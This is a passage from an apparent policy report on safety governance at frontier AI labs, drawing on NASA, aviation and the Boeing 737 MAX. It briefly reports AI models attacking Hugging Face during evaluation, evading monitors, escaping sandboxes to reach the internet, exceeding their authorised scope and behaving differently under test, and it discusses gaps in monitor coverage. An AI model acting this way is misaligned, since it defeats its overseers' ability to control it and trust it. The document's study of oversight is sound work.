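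The decision was also easier because NASA had an alternative. It flew a SpaceX capsule to the station with two empty seats, and the astronauts returned in it in March 2025. A company with no alternative to its current plan will find it harder to stop.

The reviews before launch had worked less well. NASA knew about one helium leak, and thrusters had failed on earlier flights without a crew, yet the agency approved the crewed flight. All the required officials signed off, but their approval did not protect the crew from assumptions that most of them shared. In February 2026 NASA released its investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators found hardware failures, poor leadership and gaps in testing. On earlier flights, engineers had sometimes accepted a problem without finding its cause. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also said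 that the agency's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced decisions.

### OpenAI's stops in 2026

OpenAI's first stop followed the July evaluation in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later reported that the models had been running under reduced safeguards. The company halted runs in its research clusters that used frontier models and could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then examined each workload before letting it resume.

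On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the top capability level in its framework. The company paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release for two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

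Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued during the August pause. OpenAI said that the security work came at "great cost", but did not give a figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation into the July incident alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level, and it then released the model in stages. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on September 3, said that a model like Astra now had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. The overview also reported that Astra could sometimes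 evade the company's monitors when testers told it to, which weakens any stop that relies on those monitors.

The next pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments, and they found ways to escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes a company statement that it had repaired the weaknesses and resumed on October 1. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models now train on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

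On October 22, two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's defences during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the report.

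Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Whether a safety office could have forced these stops

OpenAI's posts about the August pause in training and Astra's release attribute each decision to "we" and name no individual who made it. It is also unclear who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the 2025 edition of the company's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the decisions.

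There are two partial exceptions. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported that OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a model's release. That power would cover the releases of Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, but the August and September pauses concerned training and internal use. The second exception is the 30-minute alert rule, under which OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a particular activity themselves. This is close to stop authority, but OpenAI did not name anyone to settle disagreements among the teams, and a rule for one alert is much narrower than the power to stop a company's training for two weeks.

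OpenAI's September proposal for safety cases would go further by letting any of three senior reviewers veto a run. But all three work for the company, and a chief executive who can replace them has considerable influence over how they use their vetoes.

The stops show that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes accept delay and expense for safety. No case is known in which the head of safety wanted to stop and the chief executive did not, so it is unclear what would happen then. NASA's administrator can overrule the safety chief too, as Griffin did, so the safety chief at an AI developer that copied NASA exactly would still lack an absolute veto. The developer would, however, gain a named person who accepts the risk and a record of who disagreed.

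### A three-signature gate for a large training run

A developer could combine the three keys with the independent analysis that made the Aerospace Corporation useful. A large run would then need three signatures to start.

| Signatory | What the signature states |
|---|---|
| Leader of the run | The run matches the plan under review, and all unfinished work is on a list |
| Head of security | Isolation and monitoring work in this configuration, and a recent drill stopped a run in time |
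| Head of an independent safety office | The safety case holds up against the office's own tests |

The board of directors, not the chief executive, would appoint the head of the safety office and set its budget. If a signatory did not respond, that would count as a refusal. Each signature would cover one configuration, including the model, its tools and its network access, so a significant change would require new signatures.

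Any signatory could pause the run immediately by withdrawing. They would then have a day to explain why in writing and say what evidence would change their mind. Nobody would have to prove danger before pausing a run, but a vague worry couldn't block it indefinitely. Restarting would need all three signatures again, and after a security incident an outside assessor should verify the repairs first. OpenAI's October restart lacked such a condition, as far as its public statements show.

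The chief executive should be able to stop a run alone, but not to start one over a refusal. To challenge a refusal, the chief executive would have to take it to the board's safety committee, where the person who refused would explain their reasons directly. The run would stay paused in the meantime. The committee would need a deadline, perhaps five working days, because an open-ended delay would encourage managers to bypass the gate.

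If the directors approve the run, they should sign a description of the risk and any limits on the run, such as a ban on internet access. The approval should expire at the next scheduled review, and the company should tell its outside assessors about the approval. The directors should not be able to override a refusal over a known gap in containment. The gap would have to be closed before the run, just as a mandatory constraint in NASA's final countdown must be met before launch.

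## Internal oversight, from the accountable executive to the board

Directors deciding whether to overturn the refusal of a training run need to know how dangerous the run is, but most of their information comes from executives who want it to go ahead. Aviation rules partly address this problem by making one senior executive accountable for safety. Large companies in many industries also employ internal auditors, who check the risk managers' work and report to the board.

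### How a safety management system works

A *safety management system* (SMS) is an organisation-wide process for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls still work. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for civil aviation, brought its SMS requirements together in Annex 19. In the United States, Congress told the FAA to require airlines to have an SMS after Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people. The FAA issued its rule, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, in 2015 and extended it to charter operators and some manufacturers in 2024.

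An SMS has four components. Suppose an airline wants to start flying to an airport surrounded by mountains.

- *Safety policy.* The airline has already set out its safety objectives, who may accept which risks, and how employees can report hazards.
- *Safety risk management.* Before the first flight, staff describe the new operation, look for hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and add controls such as special training for the pilots.
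- *Safety assurance.* Once flights begin, the airline uses flight data, audits and employees' reports to check whether the controls work.
- *Safety promotion.* The airline trains its staff and tells them what it has learned.

If pilots keep approaching the runway too fast, for example, the airline has to go back to its risk analysis and ask why the training was not enough. Eastern Air Lines did not do this when its engines kept losing oil despite a revised work card. Part 5 would have required it to treat that card as a failed control.

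An AI developer could use the same triggers. It would analyze the risks before giving internal agents a new tool, and after a run of missed alerts it would reopen the analysis that had relied on the monitor. But having an SMS doesn't guarantee that people use it. An expert panel appointed by the FAA reported in 2024 that Boeing's safety procedures were so complex and changed so often that they confused employees.

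### The accountable executive

Part 5 requires each airline to name an *accountable executive*, who has final authority over operations and controls the money and staff needed to run them. The executive can delegate tasks but remains ultimately responsible for the safety of those operations. Annex 19 also requires a safety manager to run the safety management system, and ICAO's guidance says this manager should report directly to the accountable executive. The US rule doesn't use that title, but it requires designated managers to tell the executive regularly how well the system is working.

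The definition rules out a figurehead, such as a vice-president for safety who cannot ground an aircraft or pay for a repair. It also makes ignorance a poor excuse. If Arnold Aldrich had been the Shuttle's accountable executive, he would have been responsible for the system that failed to tell him about the objections to launching Challenger.

At an independent AI developer, the accountable executive would almost certainly be the chief executive. The answer is less clear at Google DeepMind, because its parent company, Alphabet, controls much of the money and many of the products that use its models. Alphabet would have to decide whether the head of the laboratory has enough authority to be accountable, and it would be useful to settle this before an accident.

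The accountable executive also wants the airline to make money, and the safety manager works for that executive. This arrangement is tolerable in aviation partly because the FAA inspects the airline and can suspend its certificate. US developers of frontier AI have no regulator with comparable powers, so more of the job of supervising the chief executive falls to the board.

### One risk followed through three lines

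The *three lines model* divides a company's risk work among three groups. Managers who run an activity are responsible for its risks and operate the controls. A separate risk office sets standards and challenges those managers. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, popularised the model and revised it in 2020.

An AI agent might do something harmful during internal use without anyone noticing. In this invented example, the company wants its monitor to catch at least 90% of harmful actions.

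The infrastructure team runs the agents and the monitor, so it owns the risk. It plants harmful actions in test sessions, finds that the monitor catches 97% of them, and reports that it has met the target.

The risk office notices that most of the planted actions in the tests are crude and asks for new ones modelled on real incidents. The catch rate falls to 92%, which is still acceptable, and the head of risk reports this to the chief executive.

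The internal auditors instead compare the company's computing bills with the monitor's logs and find that 10% of agent sessions never reached the monitor. The real catch rate is therefore about 0.9 × 92%, or 83%, and the company has been missing its target. They also find that the risk office could not have discovered the gap, because it took all its data from the infrastructure team.

The auditors report both findings to the board. The directors ask the chief executive to repair the gap by a fixed date and to keep unmonitored agents away from sensitive systems until then. After the repair, the auditors compare the bills and logs again.

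Nobody in this example lied or was careless. The infrastructure team measured what its monitor did with the sessions it received, and the risk office improved the test. The auditors contributed the most because they used records that the infrastructure team did not produce. If they had reviewed the risk office's report instead, they would probably have endorsed the 92% figure.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

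Schuett (2023) argues in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* that companies trying to build AI with human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks should have an internal audit team. Many directors work part-time and depend on senior managers for information, but a head of research whose career would benefit from a release has a reason to play down its risks. A chief audit executive can tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's assessment of how large the risks are.

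Schuett also expects internal auditors to find weaknesses in risk management before someone gets hurt, to show outsiders that the company takes governance seriously, and to give worried employees someone they can tell. The auditors would test procedures as well as read them. For example, they could ask an engineer to break a safety policy deliberately and see whether anyone notices.

In a survey of 51 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society, 86% agreed that AI developers should have an internal audit team. Schuett expects such teams to bring benefits but acknowledges that there is little evidence for them. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger controls and less fraud. Those findings may not apply to AI developers' safety work, because a team that can catch false invoices may not be able to judge whether a test for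 biological weapons skills was adequate.

He also warns that audits cost money, annoy busy people and can delay releases, and that even a good audit team would be only one layer of defence. An audit's value depends on whether the auditors are able and willing to find fault. He doubts that anyone has all the skills the job requires, so he suggests hiring a mixture of experienced auditors who can learn about AI and AI governance specialists who can learn to audit.

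Schuett suggests starting with a chief audit executive and two full-time auditors, and growing to between three and five auditors over two years. He proposes at least two people for each audit, which might take two to four weeks. At three weeks each, two auditors working together could complete about 16 audits in a 48-week year. If the company released a major model every 110 days, they would finish about five between releases. That is enough to examine the most important controls, if the team chooses them carefully.

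### What the auditors would examine, and with what access

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) break the proposal down into design choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. The auditors' mandate could cover the model, including its dangerous abilities and refusals; the systems around it, such as access controls and incident response; and governance, including who approves a release and who can override a safeguard.

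Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest because reporting lines change slowly, but they can miss the danger. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures in 2017 but had failed to patch a known flaw that hackers then exploited. Audits of a model examine the source of the risk most directly, but they go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around the model's safeguards. The paper therefore favours yearly audits for governance and stable systems, more frequent audits for fast-changing risks, and automated checks where possible.

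After an incident, auditors can complete a limited review in six to eight weeks, which is quick for an audit but slow for a frontier AI developer. OpenAI's September 2026 pause ended after 11 days, so a review that began on the first day would still have been under way when training resumed. A developer could ask its auditors to check only the repairs before a restart and finish the wider review afterwards.

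Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Employees can examine secrets that the company would not want to share externally, while the specialists add expertise and credibility. The drawbacks are extra coordination and confusion over who is responsible for a finding. Staff who move from a safety team into internal audit need a cooling-off period, or they may audit controls they designed.

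The chief audit executive would report to the board, which would approve the yearly audit plan. Schuett considers this reporting line essential and adds that senior managers must not be able to interfere. If a manager refuses access to a document or meeting, the auditors should be able to report the refusal to the board.

Auditors' access probably matters as much as their reporting line. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence: organisation charts and policies, written procedures, evidence of daily practice such as interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With only charts, policies and procedures, auditors can judge whether a control looks sensible on paper but not whether it works. Access to the weights creates a risk of theft, so they suggest secure rooms, time limits and recorded sessions.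 If the company still refuses access, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

A rough calculation shows what better access is worth to a director. Suppose that 20% of a company's controls are faulty, and that managers report every sound control and 70% of the faulty ones as working. If auditors who always pass a sound control catch a fraction $a$ of the faults that managers missed, the chance that a control with two clean reports is faulty is

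$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7 \times (1-a)}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.7 \times (1-a)}$$

With no useful audit, $a$ = 0 and the chance is about 15%, so the board has learned little from the managers' report. Auditors who catch half the missed faults reduce the chance to 8%, and those who catch 90% reduce it to under 2%. But auditors who see only the managers' summaries have an $a$ close to zero, so the board may feel reassured even though the chance has barely changed.

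### What the published safety frameworks contain

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the non-profit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully and firmly it addressed that criterion. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

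The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. Governance showed the widest gap between what companies had promised and what was clearly possible. The median there was 20%, but a company could have scored 75% by copying its competitors' best commitment on each point.

These are the results for the six companies that later signed the White House accord.

| Company | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
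|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |

Of the 12 companies, eight scored zero for an executive risk officer and seven scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's independent audit procedures. But Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed the process.

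The scores measure only what each company wrote in its framework. Meta and NVIDIA got zero for internal audit, but Schuett found from their filings that both seem to have internal audit teams, as does Alphabet. The zeros mean that the frameworks don't state a role for those teams in controlling dangerous AI. This is a serious gap, but closing it should be easier than building a team from nothing.

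There are other reasons for caution. A company may do more or less than it has promised. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third overall. They also scored the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the company dropped its pause pledge.

### How independent the existing bodies are

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer who approved training and release decisions. Employees could also notify the officer anonymously if they thought the company was breaking its rules. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. Kaplan knew the technology well, but he was a senior leader of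 the research he had to judge, so he was not an independent check. The policy did allow complaints about the officer's conduct to go to the board.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is much further from management. When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined it in July, Anthropic (2026) said the trustees were independent of its managers and investors and held no equity. The Trust advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

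The main power of Anthropic's Trust is over the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes Anthropic's plans for selling shares to the public, under which the Trust could elect and remove a majority of the directors but could not dismiss the chief executive directly. The seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

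The power to replace directors is strong but slow to use, and trustees who learn of a dangerous release afterward can only respond to the damage. The separate requirement that the Trust approve some decisions based on marginal risk is more useful here because it applies beforehand.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company staff, reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% as a source of challenge, because OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information from those leaders, and the board can reverse their decisions. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024 and left that September, which made it more independent of management. But under the framework, the committee gets its reports from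 the company's leaders and, as the zero for internal audit indicates, has no auditors to check them.

Google DeepMind has disclosed less. The framework that Stelling and colleagues scored refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". An earlier version, from February 2025, named several, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. The company has said that its co-founder Shane Legg leads the first and its chief operating officer co-chairs the second. Both councils can bring expertise and seniority to a decision, but people who help run the laboratory also lead the councils' reviews.

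The table grades these bodies on the three kinds of independence in the IEEE standard. The financial grades are the least certain because companies have published little about the bodies' budgets.

| Body | Managerial | Financial | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Weak: a senior executive who also approves releases | Weak: depends on the company | Weak: expert, but close to the work under review |
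| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Strong: elects a majority of directors | Partial: no equity, but its budget for outside help is unclear | Unclear: depends on access to analysts |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Weak: leaders can proceed without it | Weak: company staff | Partial: expert, but reviews other teams' reports |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Strong: the board can reverse decisions | Partial: a board can fund its own advice if it chooses | Weak: relies on leaders' reports |
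| Google DeepMind's review councils | Weak: senior executives lead them | Weak: depend on the company | Partial: expert insiders |

The directors and trustees have real authority over management but know the least about the models, and the experts all report to management. An internal audit team would help most by giving the directors and trustees technical staff whom the chief executive could not reassign.

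### The White House accord and the EU code

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. These layers resemble the three lines model with an outside auditor and a board committee added.

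| Layer in the accord | Closest counterpart | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking | Managers who own the risk | How well the controls must work |
| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed | The risk office and internal audit combined | Whether the team is independent of management |
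| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Outside assurance, beyond the three lines | Who qualifies, who chooses them and what they may see |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports | The board | What it must do about a serious finding |

The internal team is the weakest part of the design. It has to make sure that staff fix problems, which is a risk office's job, but the accord also refers to "internal and external auditors", and no other layer provides an internal auditor. A team that helps design a repair and then audits it is checking its own work. A company could avoid this by splitting the team in two and having only the auditors report to the board committee.

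The accord is voluntary. According to the National Law Review, it contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and does not require them to publish audit results. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it also sets no common test method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord names no accountable executive either, so if a company neglected one of the layers, it would be unclear who had to answer for it.

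Even so, the accord goes further than most of the signatories' earlier promises. None of the six scored above 25% for internal audit, and only OpenAI's framework gave a board committee a clear role in overseeing these risks. It would be a considerable change if all six companies now set up a committee supported by competent auditors.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about who does what. Developers can sign this 2025 code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its eighth commitment separates four responsibilities: overseeing serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the process works. These correspond closely to the board and the three lines. Under the code, companies should also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.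 Gomez and colleagues note that signatories must document the responsibilities and report the results of the assessments to the board or an equivalent body, but can decide how to organise and staff the assurance work.

A developer could make its promises more binding by putting these arrangements in its published framework. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A promise that a named audit executive will report to the board every quarter is easy to check. But the law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a promise to have "appropriate oversight" is hard to break.

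## Outside certification, audit and embedded evaluators

A company's safety promises are more credible when outsiders can check them. No US airline may carry passengers on an aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners certified this way crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. Frontier AI developers have no such regulator, but in autumn 2026 two of them began giving outside evaluators access, on terms the companies largely control.

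### How the FAA certifies an airliner

The FAA gives three main approvals. A *type certificate* approves the design, and a *production certificate* approves the factory and its quality system. Each finished aircraft then needs an *airworthiness certificate*, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

The type certificate takes the most work. The company and the FAA agree on which regulations apply and how the company will show that it meets each one. Engineers also sort possible failures by severity. A "major" failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one no more than about once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

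A failure's severity rating makes a large difference to the design. Suppose 400 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 1.2 million hours in total. The FAA's limits would allow up to 12 occurrences a year of a failure rated major, but only one in about 830 years if engineers had rated the same failure catastrophic.

The FAA has too few engineers to check all of this itself. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress in March 2019 that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The people who best understand a new system also tend to work for the company building it. So for decades the FAA has delegated much of the work to manufacturers' employees, who approve designs on its behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries.

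The FAA used to appoint these delegates one by one, and they dealt directly with its engineers. In 2005 it adopted a system in which it approved a unit inside the company, and the company chose the delegates. By the time of the MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had fewer than 50.

### How Boeing presented the MAX's flight control software

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air with one sensor at a time.

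Boeing had commercial reasons to play down MCAS. It wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to cut the price of each Southwest Airlines aircraft by $1 million if the FAA required that training. The House Transportation Committee's report of September 2020 quotes notes from a Boeing meeting in June 2013, where staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and more training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's delegates at Boeing agreed.

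According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also argued to regulators that the record of the KC-46, a military tanker with a similar system, was sufficient evidence, although the version on the MAX had key differences. For example, the tanker's version compared two sensors. The slide about Columbia's foam also relied on evidence from a case that differed from the one being judged.

In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, letting the software act at low speeds and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of about 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical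 pilots had deceived them. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA reminded pilots how to stop the tail from moving and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, FAA analysts estimated that without a repair there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life, or roughly one every three years. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed with 157 people aboard after MCAS reacted to another false sensor reading.

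### What Boeing's delegates knew and feared

The House committee found that several of Boeing's delegates knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. The committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

An internal Boeing survey suggests one reason. In November 2016, about four months before the FAA certified the MAX, 39% of the delegates surveyed perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee, and its chairman, Peter DeFazio, disclosed them at a hearing in October 2019.

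These figures do not show how many delegates worked on the MAX, or whether pressure changed any approval. Frightened employees may also have avoided their employer's survey, so the true share may be higher. But a regulator that relies on delegates to raise problems has a weak system if more than a quarter of them are afraid to, even if every approval they gave was correct.

People who studied the crashes disagreed about whether to blame delegation itself. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound. The House committee thought the system had left the FAA with too little oversight and the delegates with conflicts of interest. The evidence best supports a narrower criticism, that the FAA could not do without company engineers but did not have to let Boeing choose them. It also needed enough experts of its own to notice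 that different parts of the agency had different descriptions of the same software.

### The 2020 reform law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each delegate at a large manufacturer and give delegates an adviser from its own staff. Supervisors may not interfere with delegates' work, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of software that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's input.

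The law also created the expert panel that reported on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced opportunities to retaliate against delegates, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who loses work in a downturn. In the IEEE standard's terms, Boeing had improved its delegates' managerial independence more than their financial independence.

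On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon, with 177 people aboard. No one died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place, and nobody had recorded the removal. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. When the FAA audited MAX production after the accident, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks.

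This accident is weak evidence of whether the law fixed delegation, because the law mainly covered designs and the missing bolts were a production fault. It does show a limit of taking delegated work back. FAA inspectors had issued every MAX's airworthiness certificate themselves since 2019, but by the time an inspector saw the finished aircraft, a cabin panel covered the place where the bolts were missing. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again so that FAA inspectors could spend more time watching production.

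A smaller case from the same period is more direct evidence. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA said that in one of them a Boeing employee pressed a delegate to sign off a MAX that the delegate considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Such pressure had continued after the reform, but this time the FAA found out and could penalise Boeing for it.

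### Why testing a finished AI model is not enough

Outside evaluators of AI used to get a model shortly before its release and test only that version, much as the FAA's inspectors inspected the MAX after its panels were on. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also cannot show whether the company's monitors cover every use of it, which affects the risk. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them.

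Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the attack did happen during an internal evaluation.

METR had already tried assessing companies instead of single models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. Each developer then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

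GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It proposes starting with three areas: how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. Readers could use the quarterly reports to see whether a developer had repaired a weakness before its next big model, which a single pilot study cannot show.

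### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Scope | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of its monitors, agreed in outline | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run, and narrower than METR's own proposal |
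| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, with selected models, code and training data | OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models and their raw reasoning | No publication about models that only OpenAI's staff can use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, placed at OpenAI | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

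The evaluators work under such different terms that "embedded" describes them only loosely. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying, which is a form of technical independence. Goodfire's work is closer to a consultant's, because it also helps OpenAI debug training. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

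Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and the final report will list these requests and which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI may also request redactions of non-public information. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

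The ban on publishing about internal models is a serious restriction, because OpenAI may already be using those models for its own research. The board's Safety and Security Committee will still receive the full findings, which should give it technical evidence that does not come from the company's leaders.

Apollo has somewhat stronger publication rights. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

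The rule about employees may matter most. Apollo can suggest people to talk to, but if an employee who is not on OpenAI's list approaches the team, Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Suppose 10 of 1,000 employees know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 30 employees at random has about a 26% chance of reaching at least one of the 10. If anyone may approach the assessor privately, and each of the 10 does so with a probability of 20%, the chance that at least one comes forward is

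$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

If the risk of the company finding out lowers each person's probability to 2%, the result is only about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a private way to approach the assessors may be worth more than a long list of approved interviews.

Critics objected to these limits within a day. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), from a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation would not let its subject decide so much of what the investigators may see. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That reply is reasonable for a pilot, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. But Altman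 promised employee-like access without mentioning a pilot, and the assessors' access falls well short of an employee's.

### Anthropic's access for METR

In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer to meeting that pledge, though only with one evaluator. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access.

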